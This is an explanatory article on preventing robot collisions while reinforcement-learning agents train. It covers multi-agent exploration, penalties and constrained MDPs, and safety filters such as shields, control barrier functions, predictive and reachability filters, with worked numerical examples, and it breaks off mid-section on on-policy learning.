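# Collision avoidance during training in multi-agent reinforcement learning and robotics

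## Learning by trial and error among robots that can collide

Collision avoidance during training means keeping robots, vehicles or simulated agents from hitting obstacles and one another while they are still learning how to move. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. A program that starts with no information about collisions has no basis for avoiding them, so engineers sometimes place a safety filter between the program and the motors. The filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes any that could lead to a collision. This also alters the experience from which the program learns. When there are several robots, the filter must catch actions that are dangerous only in combination.

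### The learning loop

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that observes the state of its environment at each step and picks an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The agent then receives a single number as its reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The usual model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

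*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to drive through a cluttered room. The state consists of laser range readings, the robot's velocity, and the distance and direction of its goal. Each action sets a forward speed of up to half a metre per second and a turning rate. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision; on every other step, it is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal. Each run is called an episode, and by convention it ends when the robot reaches the goal, crashes or hits a time limit.

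The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of its future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash worth −10 that lies twenty steps ahead counts as about −8.2 now. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy, and the related function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if it first takes action a in state s. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, improves its estimate of Q after every step. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule that amounts to a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest evidence:

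$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

where s′ is the next state and b ranges over the actions available there. The quantity y is the latest evidence of what the action is worth: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate towards y.

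Finding the action with the highest value is difficult when actions are continuous quantities such as speeds, so much robot learning uses actor-critic methods instead. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network, and the critic is a learned value function. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its result is better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it is worse.

Algorithms also differ in whose actions they can learn from. An on-policy method, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates a policy only from actions that policy chose. An off-policy method, such as soft actor-critic, can also use actions chosen in some other way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) separates the target policy, which the algorithm improves, from the behaviour policy, which acts in the world and may be a human demonstrator or a conventional controller. Off-policy methods can reuse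 old experience many times, which helps when new interaction is costly or slow, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). On-policy methods tend to be simpler and more stable. The distinction matters when a filter changes an action, because the robot then does something its policy did not choose.

### Several learners in one world

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a discount factor, a transition rule, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. The transition rule depends on the joint action, which is the combination of the actions that all agents take at one moment, so an agent's own action has no fixed outcome.

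In one example, two agents, blue and orange, are in a row of cells, with blue immediately to the left of orange. Each can move left, move right or stay. If blue moves right, they collide if orange stays but not if orange moves right at the same moment, so whether moving right is safe for blue depends on what orange does. The number of possible joint actions also grows quickly with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have nearly ten million.

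The rewards determine how far the agents' interests align. In a fully cooperative game, all agents share one reward, such as the total number of deliveries made by a warehouse fleet. In a fully competitive game, one agent's gain is another's loss. Most traffic falls between the two, because drivers compete to arrive first but all want to avoid a crash.

Training can use information that the agents will lack later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative problems. Each agent i has a policy that depends only on its own observation, $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, while a central critic $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ may use the full world state and every agent's action. After training, the critic is discarded, and each agent acts on what it can sense and any messages the system allows. A safety filter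 that needs the joint action also requires information that the agents lack after training, but it cannot be discarded if they still depend on it.

Each agent can also run its own single-agent algorithm without a central critic, treating the other agents as part of its environment. Amato notes that agents have to learn this way when no central training phase is available, and shows that each agent estimates the value of its own action averaged over whatever the others did during training. For example, a robot might learn to enter a narrow doorway while another robot gives way 95 times in 100. With a reward of +10 for getting through and −10 for a crash, the estimated value of entering settles near 9. If the other robot then learns to hurry and gives way only half the time, the true value of entering drops to zero, but the first robot's estimate stays near 9 until new collisions lower it.

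Each learner's environment includes the other learners, so its rules keep changing as they learn. Researchers call this nonstationarity. As ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out, the convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume an environment whose rules stay fixed, and that assumption no longer holds. An agent that has learned to avoid its neighbours can therefore hit them once their behaviour changes, even if it has forgotten nothing.

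### Why exploration causes collisions

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so every practical algorithm adds some exploration. The simplest rule, ε-greedy, picks the best-rated action most of the time and a random action with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, an episode of 200 steps contains about twenty random actions. Other rules favour promising actions or, for continuous controls, add noise to the commanded speed. None of these rules accounts for where the walls are. At the start of training the ratings are arbitrary, so the best-rated action is hardly better informed than a random one.

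Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) observe in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent executes undesired actions several times on its way to a high reward. Inertia makes this worse for robots. A robot that has picked up speed may become unable to stop well before it touches anything, so the action that made the crash unavoidable can look harmless at the time.

The problem grows with the number of robots. If ten robots each act at random one time in ten, the chance that at least one does so in any given step is about 65 per cent. The others may have learned good manoeuvres around that robot's normal behaviour, but at that moment it is behaving differently.

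### Penalties and collision budgets

The obvious remedy, used in the navigation example, is to subtract something from the reward for every collision. This teaches agents to avoid collisions, but they have to collide to learn it. Suppose the Q-learning rule has a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of zero, and a crash brings a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. The first crash lowers the estimate for that action in that state to −1, the second to −1.9, and the seventh to about −5.2. One crash may be enough to make the agent prefer another action in that exact state. The agent learns less about the state half a metre to the left, unless the neural network generalises well, and random exploration will keep leading it back to the bad action anyway. Raising the penalty to 1,000 makes the agent learn more from each crash, but has no effect before the first one.

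A penalty also discourages collisions without forbidding them. If reaching the goal earns +10, a crash earns −10, and there are no other rewards, a policy that arrives 80 per cent of the time and crashes 20 per cent of the time has an expected return of 6, while standing still earns 0. A designer can increase the penalty until crashing this often is worse than standing still, but if the penalty is too large, standing still may become the best policy of all. Krasowski and colleagues class penalties among "soft constraints": the agent can explore every state and action, the early phase of training can be unsafe, and even the finished policy has no formal guarantee. They also note that soft constraints have the advantage of needing no model of the robot or its surroundings, which makes them a good choice where a collision does no serious damage.

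A more principled alternative treats safety as a separate quantity. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, review methods that rest on the constrained Markov decision process, which gives the agent a cost $c_t$ alongside its reward. In a common form the agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

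If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, then d limits the number of collisions. The designer no longer has to guess how many metres of progress a collision is worth. For several agents, Amato describes a version in which each agent has its own cost function and limit.

But the constraint limits only the expected number of collisions, so individual episodes can still end in one. If a crash ends the episode and discounting is ignored, a budget of d = 0.01 allows an average of one collision per hundred episodes, or a hundred over 10,000 training episodes. This count assumes that the agent meets the limit from the start of training. Many algorithms use a multiplier, in effect a collision penalty that rises while measured collisions are over budget and falls when they are under, so collisions have to occur before the penalty can rise. Amato notes that methods of this type approach the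 limit only over a number of updates.

Setting the collision budget d to zero does not prevent collisions during training. In theory, the constraint rules out every action that might cause a collision, but the learner still has to find out which actions those are, and without prior knowledge it can do so only by colliding. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists constrained decision processes and protective shields together as established ways to save hardware from catastrophic collisions during learning. Constrained decision processes limit only the expected cost, so individual violations remain possible, whereas shields check every action and can exclude violations, given a sufficiently accurate model of what each action will do.

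### A reset or a broken robot

How much collisions matter during training depends on where the training takes place. A collision in deployment means that the robot has failed, but one in simulated training provides data that may be useful. After a crash, a simulator normally resets the robot to a new starting point and continues. Wang and colleagues argue that resetting after every crash wastes information. They let the simulated robot hit obstacles several times in the same scene, up to a fixed limit, so that it gets more practice in the places where it has difficulty.

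On a physical robot, collecting the same data point can break a gearbox. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the field's preference for simulation to the time and money that physical experiments take. The four-legged research robot it presents costs about $2,200 in parts and is designed to survive the wear of exploration, with 3D-printed legs that a laboratory can replace quickly. Few industrial robots tolerate damage as well. *SLAC* (2025), which describes a method for training real robots, warns that learning with no notion of safety can irreversibly damage hardware, so the method applies its collision penalties in simulation first. Collisions can also injure people. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, an entry based on a US workplace-safety report, describes an automated guided vehicle that drove its forks into a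 worker's leg in June 2021. Nothing in the entry suggests that the vehicle was learning at the time, but a vehicle of that weight could cause the same injury during training.

Developers often confine crashes to simulation and put only finished policies on robots. But Lupu and colleagues point out that a robot in use meets conditions that its designers did not know about or modelled badly, such as overheating motors, and they want robots to keep learning there. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that start from simulated training and continue to learn on the hardware, using more than a hundred physical training runs. A robot that keeps learning also keeps exploring, so it can still collide. *SafeExplorer* (2026) states that physical robots still need emergency stops and human supervision, even with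 software that reduces accidents in training.

A safety filter is attractive because it acts before a collision, whereas penalties and budgets respond to collisions that have already happened. How to use one depends on three questions. The first is whether it should run during training, in deployment, or both. The second is how it affects the learner's experience, since the filter sometimes replaces the action the policy chose, and the robot then does not experience the crash that action would have caused. The third is how many agents can explore at the same time without colliding, since the safety of each agent's action depends on what all the others are about to do.

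## How a safety filter decides which actions are safe

A safety filter must check whether the robot can still avoid a collision after an action, not only whether the action causes contact at the next step. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s with 0.8 m of clearance, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 2 m/s every second. A tenth of a second later it is still about 0.6 m from the wall, so a filter that looks only that far ahead would allow the action. But the robot's stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its strongest braking. That is 1 m here, so the crash is already unavoidable. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) raise this objection to "safety layers", which replace the learner's action with the closest one that avoids a violation at the next time step but guarantee nothing about later steps.

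### Safe sets

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, start from a failure set, which contains every state that the designer wants to rule out, such as contact with a wall. A state outside the failure set can still be unsafe, and their example is a drone that is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A safe set Ω must therefore meet two conditions. It contains no failure state, and some policy π keeps the robot inside it:

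$$f(x, \pi(x), d) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ and every } d \in D$$

Here f is a model that gives the next state from the current state x, the action and a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind or an error in the model. D is the range of disturbances that the designer allows for. The condition covers only one step, but the next state is also in Ω, so the policy has a suitable action there too, and so on without end. A filter can therefore guarantee safety for all future time by checking that a single step ends in Ω.

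For the braking robot, one safe set consists of all states in which the clearance is at least v²/(2b). With 0.8 m of clearance, the robot is outside this set at 2 m/s but inside it at 1.2 m/s, where it needs only 0.36 m to stop. Full braking then keeps it inside, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the clearance.

Safe sets can be very small. For example, among fixed obstacles, the states in which the robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, since it can stay there by never moving. However, a robot that never moves is of little use. The largest safe set, called the maximal safe set Ω*, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

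### Least restrictive and conservative filters

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, use the maximal safe set to define an ideal filter. In each state s, the safe actions are those whose every possible outcome lies in Ω*. The filter is a function φ that takes the state and the proposed action a and returns the executed action. It is least restrictive if it meets two conditions:

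$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

A least restrictive safety filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if it is safe and replaces it with a safe action if it is not. The definition doesn't specify which safe action to use as the replacement. The filter can choose the one closest to the proposed action, or it can brake as hard as possible whenever it intervenes.

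A conservative filter also blocks some safe actions, usually because it works with a smaller safe set. If the designer of the braking robot assumes brakes half as strong as the real ones, the filter requires 0.72 m of clearance at 1.2 m/s when 0.36 m would be enough. This is sensible if the brakes may wear, but caution can also keep a robot from doing its job. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe enough gap to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

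The maximal safe set is hard to compute for most robots, so practical filters approximate it. The four common designs differ in how they describe the safe set and how much they compute in advance.

| Design | What it needs | Work done beforehand | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model of the world and a formal safety rule | Find the safe actions in every state of the model | Look up the current state |
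| Control barrier function | A model of how actions change the state, with a function that is positive in safe states | Design the function | Find the closest action that satisfies an inequality |
| Predictive filter | A model of motion with limits on its error | Find a small set of states known to be safe | Search for a plan that ends in that set |
| Reachability filter | A model of motion with limits on actions and disturbances | Compute a safety value for every state, and a fallback policy | Look up the value and switch to the fallback if necessary |

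### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A collision rule can be as simple as "always, no contact". The designer also supplies an abstraction, a finite model that groups real-world states and lists everything that might follow each action. In the paper's driving example, the shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall.

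An algorithm then treats safety as a game. The system chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction allows, and the system wins if it never breaks the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains how to solve the game backwards, using the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells in a gusty wind. The algorithm starts with a list of the cells that contain buildings. It adds every cell from which, whichever way the drone moves, the wind could carry it into a listed cell, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The cells left off the list form the winning region, which is the maximal safe set of the finite model. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in that region.

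In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the water level in a tank must always stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could bring the level to 100 before the valve could close. Building the shield from a game with 602 states took less than a second.

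A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. This suits algorithms that can exclude forbidden actions, as some versions of PPO can. A shield placed after the agent replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. This works with any learner, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The basic version substitutes an arbitrary but fixed safe action. If the agent ranks actions instead of choosing one, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action.

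Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as the abstraction permits. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice would be certain to prevent. If the abstraction is coarse, the shield may still block actions that are safe in the real world. If the real environment behaves in a way that the abstraction excludes, the safety guarantee no longer holds. In the driving example, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The shield took two seconds to compute, but the track was small and simulated. Koenighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states and warn that real applications may need far larger models.

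A shield can also be designed for worlds in which no action is free of risk. It allows an action if the agent could then keep the probability of a violation over a fixed number of steps at or below a threshold. Because each check assumes that the agent will choose the safest actions from then on, the overall probability of a violation can exceed the threshold if the agent takes the permitted risk at every step.

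### Control barrier functions

A robot's speed can take any value in a range, and listing states and actions is then awkward. A control barrier function h describes the safe set with a formula instead: h is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, who use such a filter to train a humanoid robot, write the condition for a robot at position q that can set its velocity v directly:

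$$\nabla h(q)^{\top} v \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(q)$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes when the robot moves at velocity v. The constant α, the barrier rate, sets how quickly h may decrease. Far from the boundary, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at h = 0, h may not decrease any further.

Suppose h is a robot's clearance to a wall, initially 0.8 m, and the barrier rate is 1 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at no more than 0.8 m/s. If the learner's policy proposes 1.2 m/s, the filter executes 0.8 m/s, a correction of 0.4 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing 1.2 m/s, the filter slows the robot as it gets closer. The clearance is about 0.29 m after one second and 0.11 m after two, and in continuous time it never reaches zero.

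In general the filter looks for the velocity that satisfies the condition and differs least from the proposal:

$$\min_{v}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert v - v_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^{\top} v \ge b, \qquad a = \nabla h(q),\ \ b = -\alpha h(q)$$

With only one such constraint, there is an exact solution that a computer can evaluate directly:

$$v_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} v_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } a^{\top} v_{\text{proposed}} \ge b \\[4pt] v_{\text{proposed}} + \dfrac{b - a^{\top} v_{\text{proposed}}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

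Suppose the robot near the wall also moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, so that its proposed velocity is (1.2, 0.5), where the first number is its speed towards the wall. Clearance falls as the robot advances, so a = (−1, 0), and b = −0.8. The dot product of a and the proposed velocity is −1.2, which is below b by 0.4. The formula therefore adds 0.4 times (−1, 0), and the executed velocity is (0.8, 0.5). The filter removes only the excess speed towards the wall and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

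This filter is conservative. A robot that can change its velocity instantly could safely drive at 1.2 m/s with 0.8 m to spare and stop later. The filter slows it only because the designer chose a barrier rate of 1 per second. A rate of 2 per second would permit 1.6 m/s. A higher rate interferes less but lets the robot move faster near the wall.

A barrier function is valid only if, in every safe state, the robot has some action that satisfies the condition. Clearance alone is not valid for the braking robot in the opening example, because braking cannot instantly change how fast the robot is approaching the wall. A function that includes speed, such as the clearance minus v²/(2b), solves this problem. Yang and colleagues instead apply the barrier to a simplified model, such as the humanoid's horizontal velocity, without modelling every joint. The guarantee then depends on how well the robot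 follows the velocity that the filter outputs. The short formula handles only one constraint at a time. Yang and colleagues use the clearance to the nearest obstacle or wall, while filters for teams often have a separate barrier for each pair of robots and need a numerical solver.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter never writes down the whole safe set. At each step it tries to find a plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. In the version that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe, the designer supplies an approximate model of motion and a limit on its error. The designer also needs a terminal set, a small safe set with a simple controller that keeps the robot inside it. For a wheeled robot, standing still clear of obstacles will often do. If a is the proposed action and H the number of steps the filter looks ahead, the problem in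 its simplest form is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \lVert u_0 - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_i \subseteq X_{\text{allowed}} \ \text{ for } i < H, \qquad X_H \subseteq X_{\text{terminal}}$$

where the set X_i contains every state that the robot might be in after i steps, given the possible errors in the model. The robot carries out only u₀, the first action of the plan. At the next step the filter solves the problem again.

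The filter solves this problem repeatedly, and once it has found a plan, it will have one at every later step as long as the model's error stays within its limit. At each new step, it can reuse the rest of the previous plan and add one action from the terminal controller at the end. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that stores such a plan, for example a sequence that brakes the robot to a standstill. The paper includes a proof that if the first proposal passes unchanged, the robot stays safe at every later step.

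Suppose a robot that can brake at 2 m/s² is 0.8 m from the wall, and its policy proposes to travel at 1.2 m/s for the next tenth of a second. The robot would cover 0.12 m, then another 0.36 m while braking, and stop 0.32 m from the wall. A predictive filter would allow this, whereas the barrier filter of the previous example reduces the speed to 0.8 m/s. This plan takes seven steps, one at 1.2 m/s and six of braking. If the predictive filter planned only four steps ahead, no plan that began at 1.2 m/s could end at rest, so the filter would block the proposal even though it is safe.

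How a filter accounts for errors also affects how conservative it is. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) presents a new design that is less conservative than a standard predictive filter on the same example, so it intervenes less as the robot explores. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, predictive filters tend to need less computation in advance than other designs but more while the robot is running, because they solve an optimisation problem at every step.

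### Reachability filters

Reachability analysis does the hard work in advance. It computes the maximal safe set of the model itself, by finding out how close the robot would come to an obstacle if it did its best to stay away and the disturbances were as bad as the model allows. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define a safety value function that amounts to

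$$V(x) = \max_{\text{actions}} \ \min_{\text{disturbances}} \ \min_{\tau \ge 0} \ \ell(x(\tau))$$

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside it, and x(τ) is the state a time τ later. If V is positive, the robot can stay clear whatever happens. If V is negative, disturbances could force a collision despite the best response. With 0.8 m of clearance and brakes of 2 m/s², the value at 1.2 m/s is 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44 m, the gap that would remain if the robot braked at once. At 2 m/s the value is −0.2 m.

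The same computation gives a fallback policy, which always chooses the action that raises V fastest or, if none does, the one that lowers it most slowly. The simplest filter executes the proposed action while V is positive and switches to the fallback when V reaches zero. *Safety with Agency* (2025) similarly uses reachability analysis for assisted motor racing. It aims to keep the car within the maximal safe set and override only actions that would compromise future safety.

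The drawback is that a robot moving along the edge of the safe set can jerk between its own policy and emergency manoeuvres, because the fallback policy tends to use the motors' full power. Borquez and colleagues propose two gentler versions. One still intervenes only when V reaches zero, but then picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. The other limits how fast V may fall at every moment, using the same kind of inequality as a control barrier function. Wherever V is smooth, it is a valid barrier function for any barrier rate, so one doesn't have to be found by hand. In a simulated flight of a blimp among spherical obstacles, this second version behaved much like a filter with a conventional barrier function. The flight with the conventional barrier performed slightly worse because that barrier treated a larger region as unsafe.

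V must be computed beforehand, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a small wheeled robot with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, Borquez and colleagues computed V on a grid of about 5.1 million points. At a hundred points per variable, a grid for six variables would need a trillion points. For a rocket model with six variables, they trained a neural network to approximate V, so the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy.

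### Safe starts and sampled time

All four designs show that a robot in a safe state can move to another safe state, but this does not cover a robot that starts outside the safe set. No filter can prevent a collision if the robot begins an episode 0.8 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s. Oh and colleagues therefore assume that every training episode starts in the maximal safe set. A physical robot can usually meet this condition by starting at rest in a clear space, but a simulator that resets the robot to a random position and speed may not. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues test each random start with the predictive filter, and if the filter cannot find a safe plan, the simulator draws another start. If a shielded agent still ends up outside the winning region, Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a prepared fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

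A filter can also fail between time steps. The barrier condition and the switch at V = 0 rely on the filter being able to react at every instant, but a real controller chooses an action and holds it until the next step. In the blimp simulation, both filters that switched only when V reached zero let the blimp penetrate obstacles slightly, partly because they switched a moment too late. On the physical wheeled robot, Borquez and colleagues set the filter to switch at V = 0.05 instead, and the robot avoided the obstacles.

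Yang and colleagues calculate how much a barrier filter can lose in this way. They consider a robot that follows its commanded velocity exactly, in steps of length Δt, with each velocity satisfying the continuous-time condition. They prove that after k steps

$$h(q_k) \;\ge\; (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h(q_0) \;-\; \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

provided that αΔt is greater than 0 and at most 1. The first term is the sampled version of the gradual approach to the wall. With a barrier rate of 1 per second and steps of 0.1 s, the robot that starts with 0.8 m of clearance keeps at least 90 per cent of it at each step, so it has at least 0.72 m after one step and 0.648 m after two. The proviso matters because a robot that held its permitted 0.8 m/s for 1.5 s would travel 1.2 m and hit the wall.

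The second term covers the curvature of h. The filter treats h as if it changed linearly during each step, and μ(Δt) is the largest error this causes in one step. For a flat wall the error is zero. For a curved wall, consider the example of a robot inside a round room, 2 m from the centre, moving at 1 m/s parallel to the nearest part of the wall. Under the continuous-time condition this motion is harmless, since the clearance is not changing at that instant. But in a step of 0.1 s the robot travels 10 cm in a straight line while the wall curves inwards, and it loses about 2.5 mm of clearance. If that is the largest error anywhere on its path, the second term is 0.0025/0.1, or 2.5 cm. The bound then allows h to fall as low as −2.5 cm, which would be a collision.

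Shorter steps help because the error in each step shrinks faster than the step. With steps of 0.01 s, the possible loss in the round room falls to about 2.5 mm. Yang and colleagues consider steps of 0.01 s or less to be short enough in most cases to use the continuous-time condition directly. A designer who cannot shorten the steps can define h as the clearance minus 2.5 cm, so that the robot does not touch the wall even if h falls to its lower limit. The bound applies only at the ends of steps, but Hsu and colleagues caution that a robot must also be safe between them.

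## What a learner records when its action is changed

After each step, a learning algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and uses them to improve its policy. A safety filter makes it unclear which action to store, because the robot may have executed a different action from the one the policy proposed. The better choice depends on how the filter picks a substitute and on whether the algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy.

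### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they deal with unsafe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which can be chosen at random or come from a fallback controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the learner proposed. Masking removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. A reachability filter that switches to its fallback policy uses replacement. Barrier and predictive filters usually use projection, and a shield placed before the agent uses masking.

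Replacement can take less computation than projection or masking because it needs only one safe action. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem, and masking requires a description of all the safe actions, or at least a large share of them.

The same policy also behaves very differently under the three methods. For example, when the robot is 0.8 m from a wall, a barrier filter limits its approach to 0.8 m/s. If its policy draws speeds from a Gaussian with a mean of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, about 75 per cent of its proposals exceed that limit. In this example, random replacement picks a speed uniformly between 0 and 0.8 m/s, and the fallback is to stop.

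| Method | What happens to the 75 per cent of proposals above 0.8 m/s | Average executed speed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The robot executes them | 1.00 m/s |
| Projection | The robot drives at exactly 0.8 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| Random replacement | The robot drives at a random speed from 0 to 0.8 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| Fallback | The robot stops | 0.16 m/s |
| Masking | The policy cannot make them and draws only speeds up to 0.8 m/s | 0.62 m/s |

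With projection, the robot spends three quarters of its steps at the edge of what the filter allows and learns relatively little about slower speeds. A fallback similarly concentrates experience on the fallback action. Random replacement spreads experience over all the safe speeds, but the robot has trouble exploiting what it has learned because most of its actions are random.

Masking is simple when the agent chooses from a list. The algorithm sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to one. Masking continuous actions is harder. The first version Krasowski and colleagues proposed scales the whole range of actions down to the safe range and requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the robot can drive at anything from −2 to 2 m/s, the safe range would have to run from −0.8 to 0.8 m/s. A proposal of 1.0 m/s would become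 0.4 m/s, and the robot could no longer reverse away from the wall faster than 0.8 m/s, even though doing so is safe.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, instead cut off the unsafe part of the distribution, which is the kind of masking shown in the table:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)\,/\,Z(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

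Here Z(s) is the probability that the original policy would choose a safe action. It is about 0.25 at the wall, so every safe speed becomes about four times as likely.

The learner must account for Z when it updates the policy. Earlier work used the probabilities of the uncut distribution as an approximation, and Stolz and colleagues report that this severely degrades performance. The wall example suggests why. Suppose the robot drives at 0.6 m/s and does better than expected. Under the uncut distribution, 0.6 m/s is unusually slow, so the algorithm lowers the mean sharply. But the masked robot averages 0.62 m/s, so 0.6 m/s is an ordinary speed for it, and the correct change to the mean is only about a twentieth as large.

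Drawing from the cut distribution can also be slow. The obvious method is to draw from the original distribution until a safe action comes up, which takes four attempts on average at the wall but would take more than 30,000 if the policy's mean drifted to 2.0 m/s. Stolz and colleagues therefore cap the number of attempts and then switch to a random walk inside the safe set, which is slower per sample but sure to produce a safe action.

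### Four records of one step

Suppose the robot at the wall proposes 1.2 m/s, and a projecting filter reduces this to 0.8 m/s for a tenth of a second. The clearance falls from 0.8 m to 0.72 m. If the robot earns one point for every metre it advances, its reward is 0.08. Suppose the correction penalty is the square of the correction, which is 0.4² = 0.16. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four things that the learner could store:

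| Record | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.8 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.08 | 0.72 m |
| Proposed action with correction penalty | 0.8 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08 | 0.72 m |
| Executed action | 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.08 | 0.72 m |
| Both | 0.8 m | 1.2 m/s, and 0.8 m/s in a separate record | −0.08 for 1.2 m/s, 0.08 for 0.8 m/s | 0.72 m in each |

The penalty can also be a constant applied whenever the filter intervenes, as in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared correction, which also measures how far the proposed action was from being safe.

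The record with the proposed action correctly describes the filtered environment, in which every action first passes through the filter. In that environment, proposing 1.2 m/s at this distance moves the robot 8 cm. The record would be wrong without the filter, because a robot that drove at 1.2 m/s would have advanced 12 cm. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action. Otherwise, the critic credits outcomes to actions that the robot never carried out.

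*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) turns these two readings into two ways of building the learner. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic estimates the value of proposed actions, or as part of the policy, so that it estimates the value of executed actions. The second design must also project the next action when computing the critic's target, because the critic's estimates are meaningless outside the safe set. Under mild assumptions, the best attainable values are the same for both designs, but learning can still differ between them, and mixing them up causes problems.

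### Why on-policy learners need the proposed action

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes that its recorded actions were sampled from its policy. Recording the executed action breaks this assumption whenever the filter intervenes.

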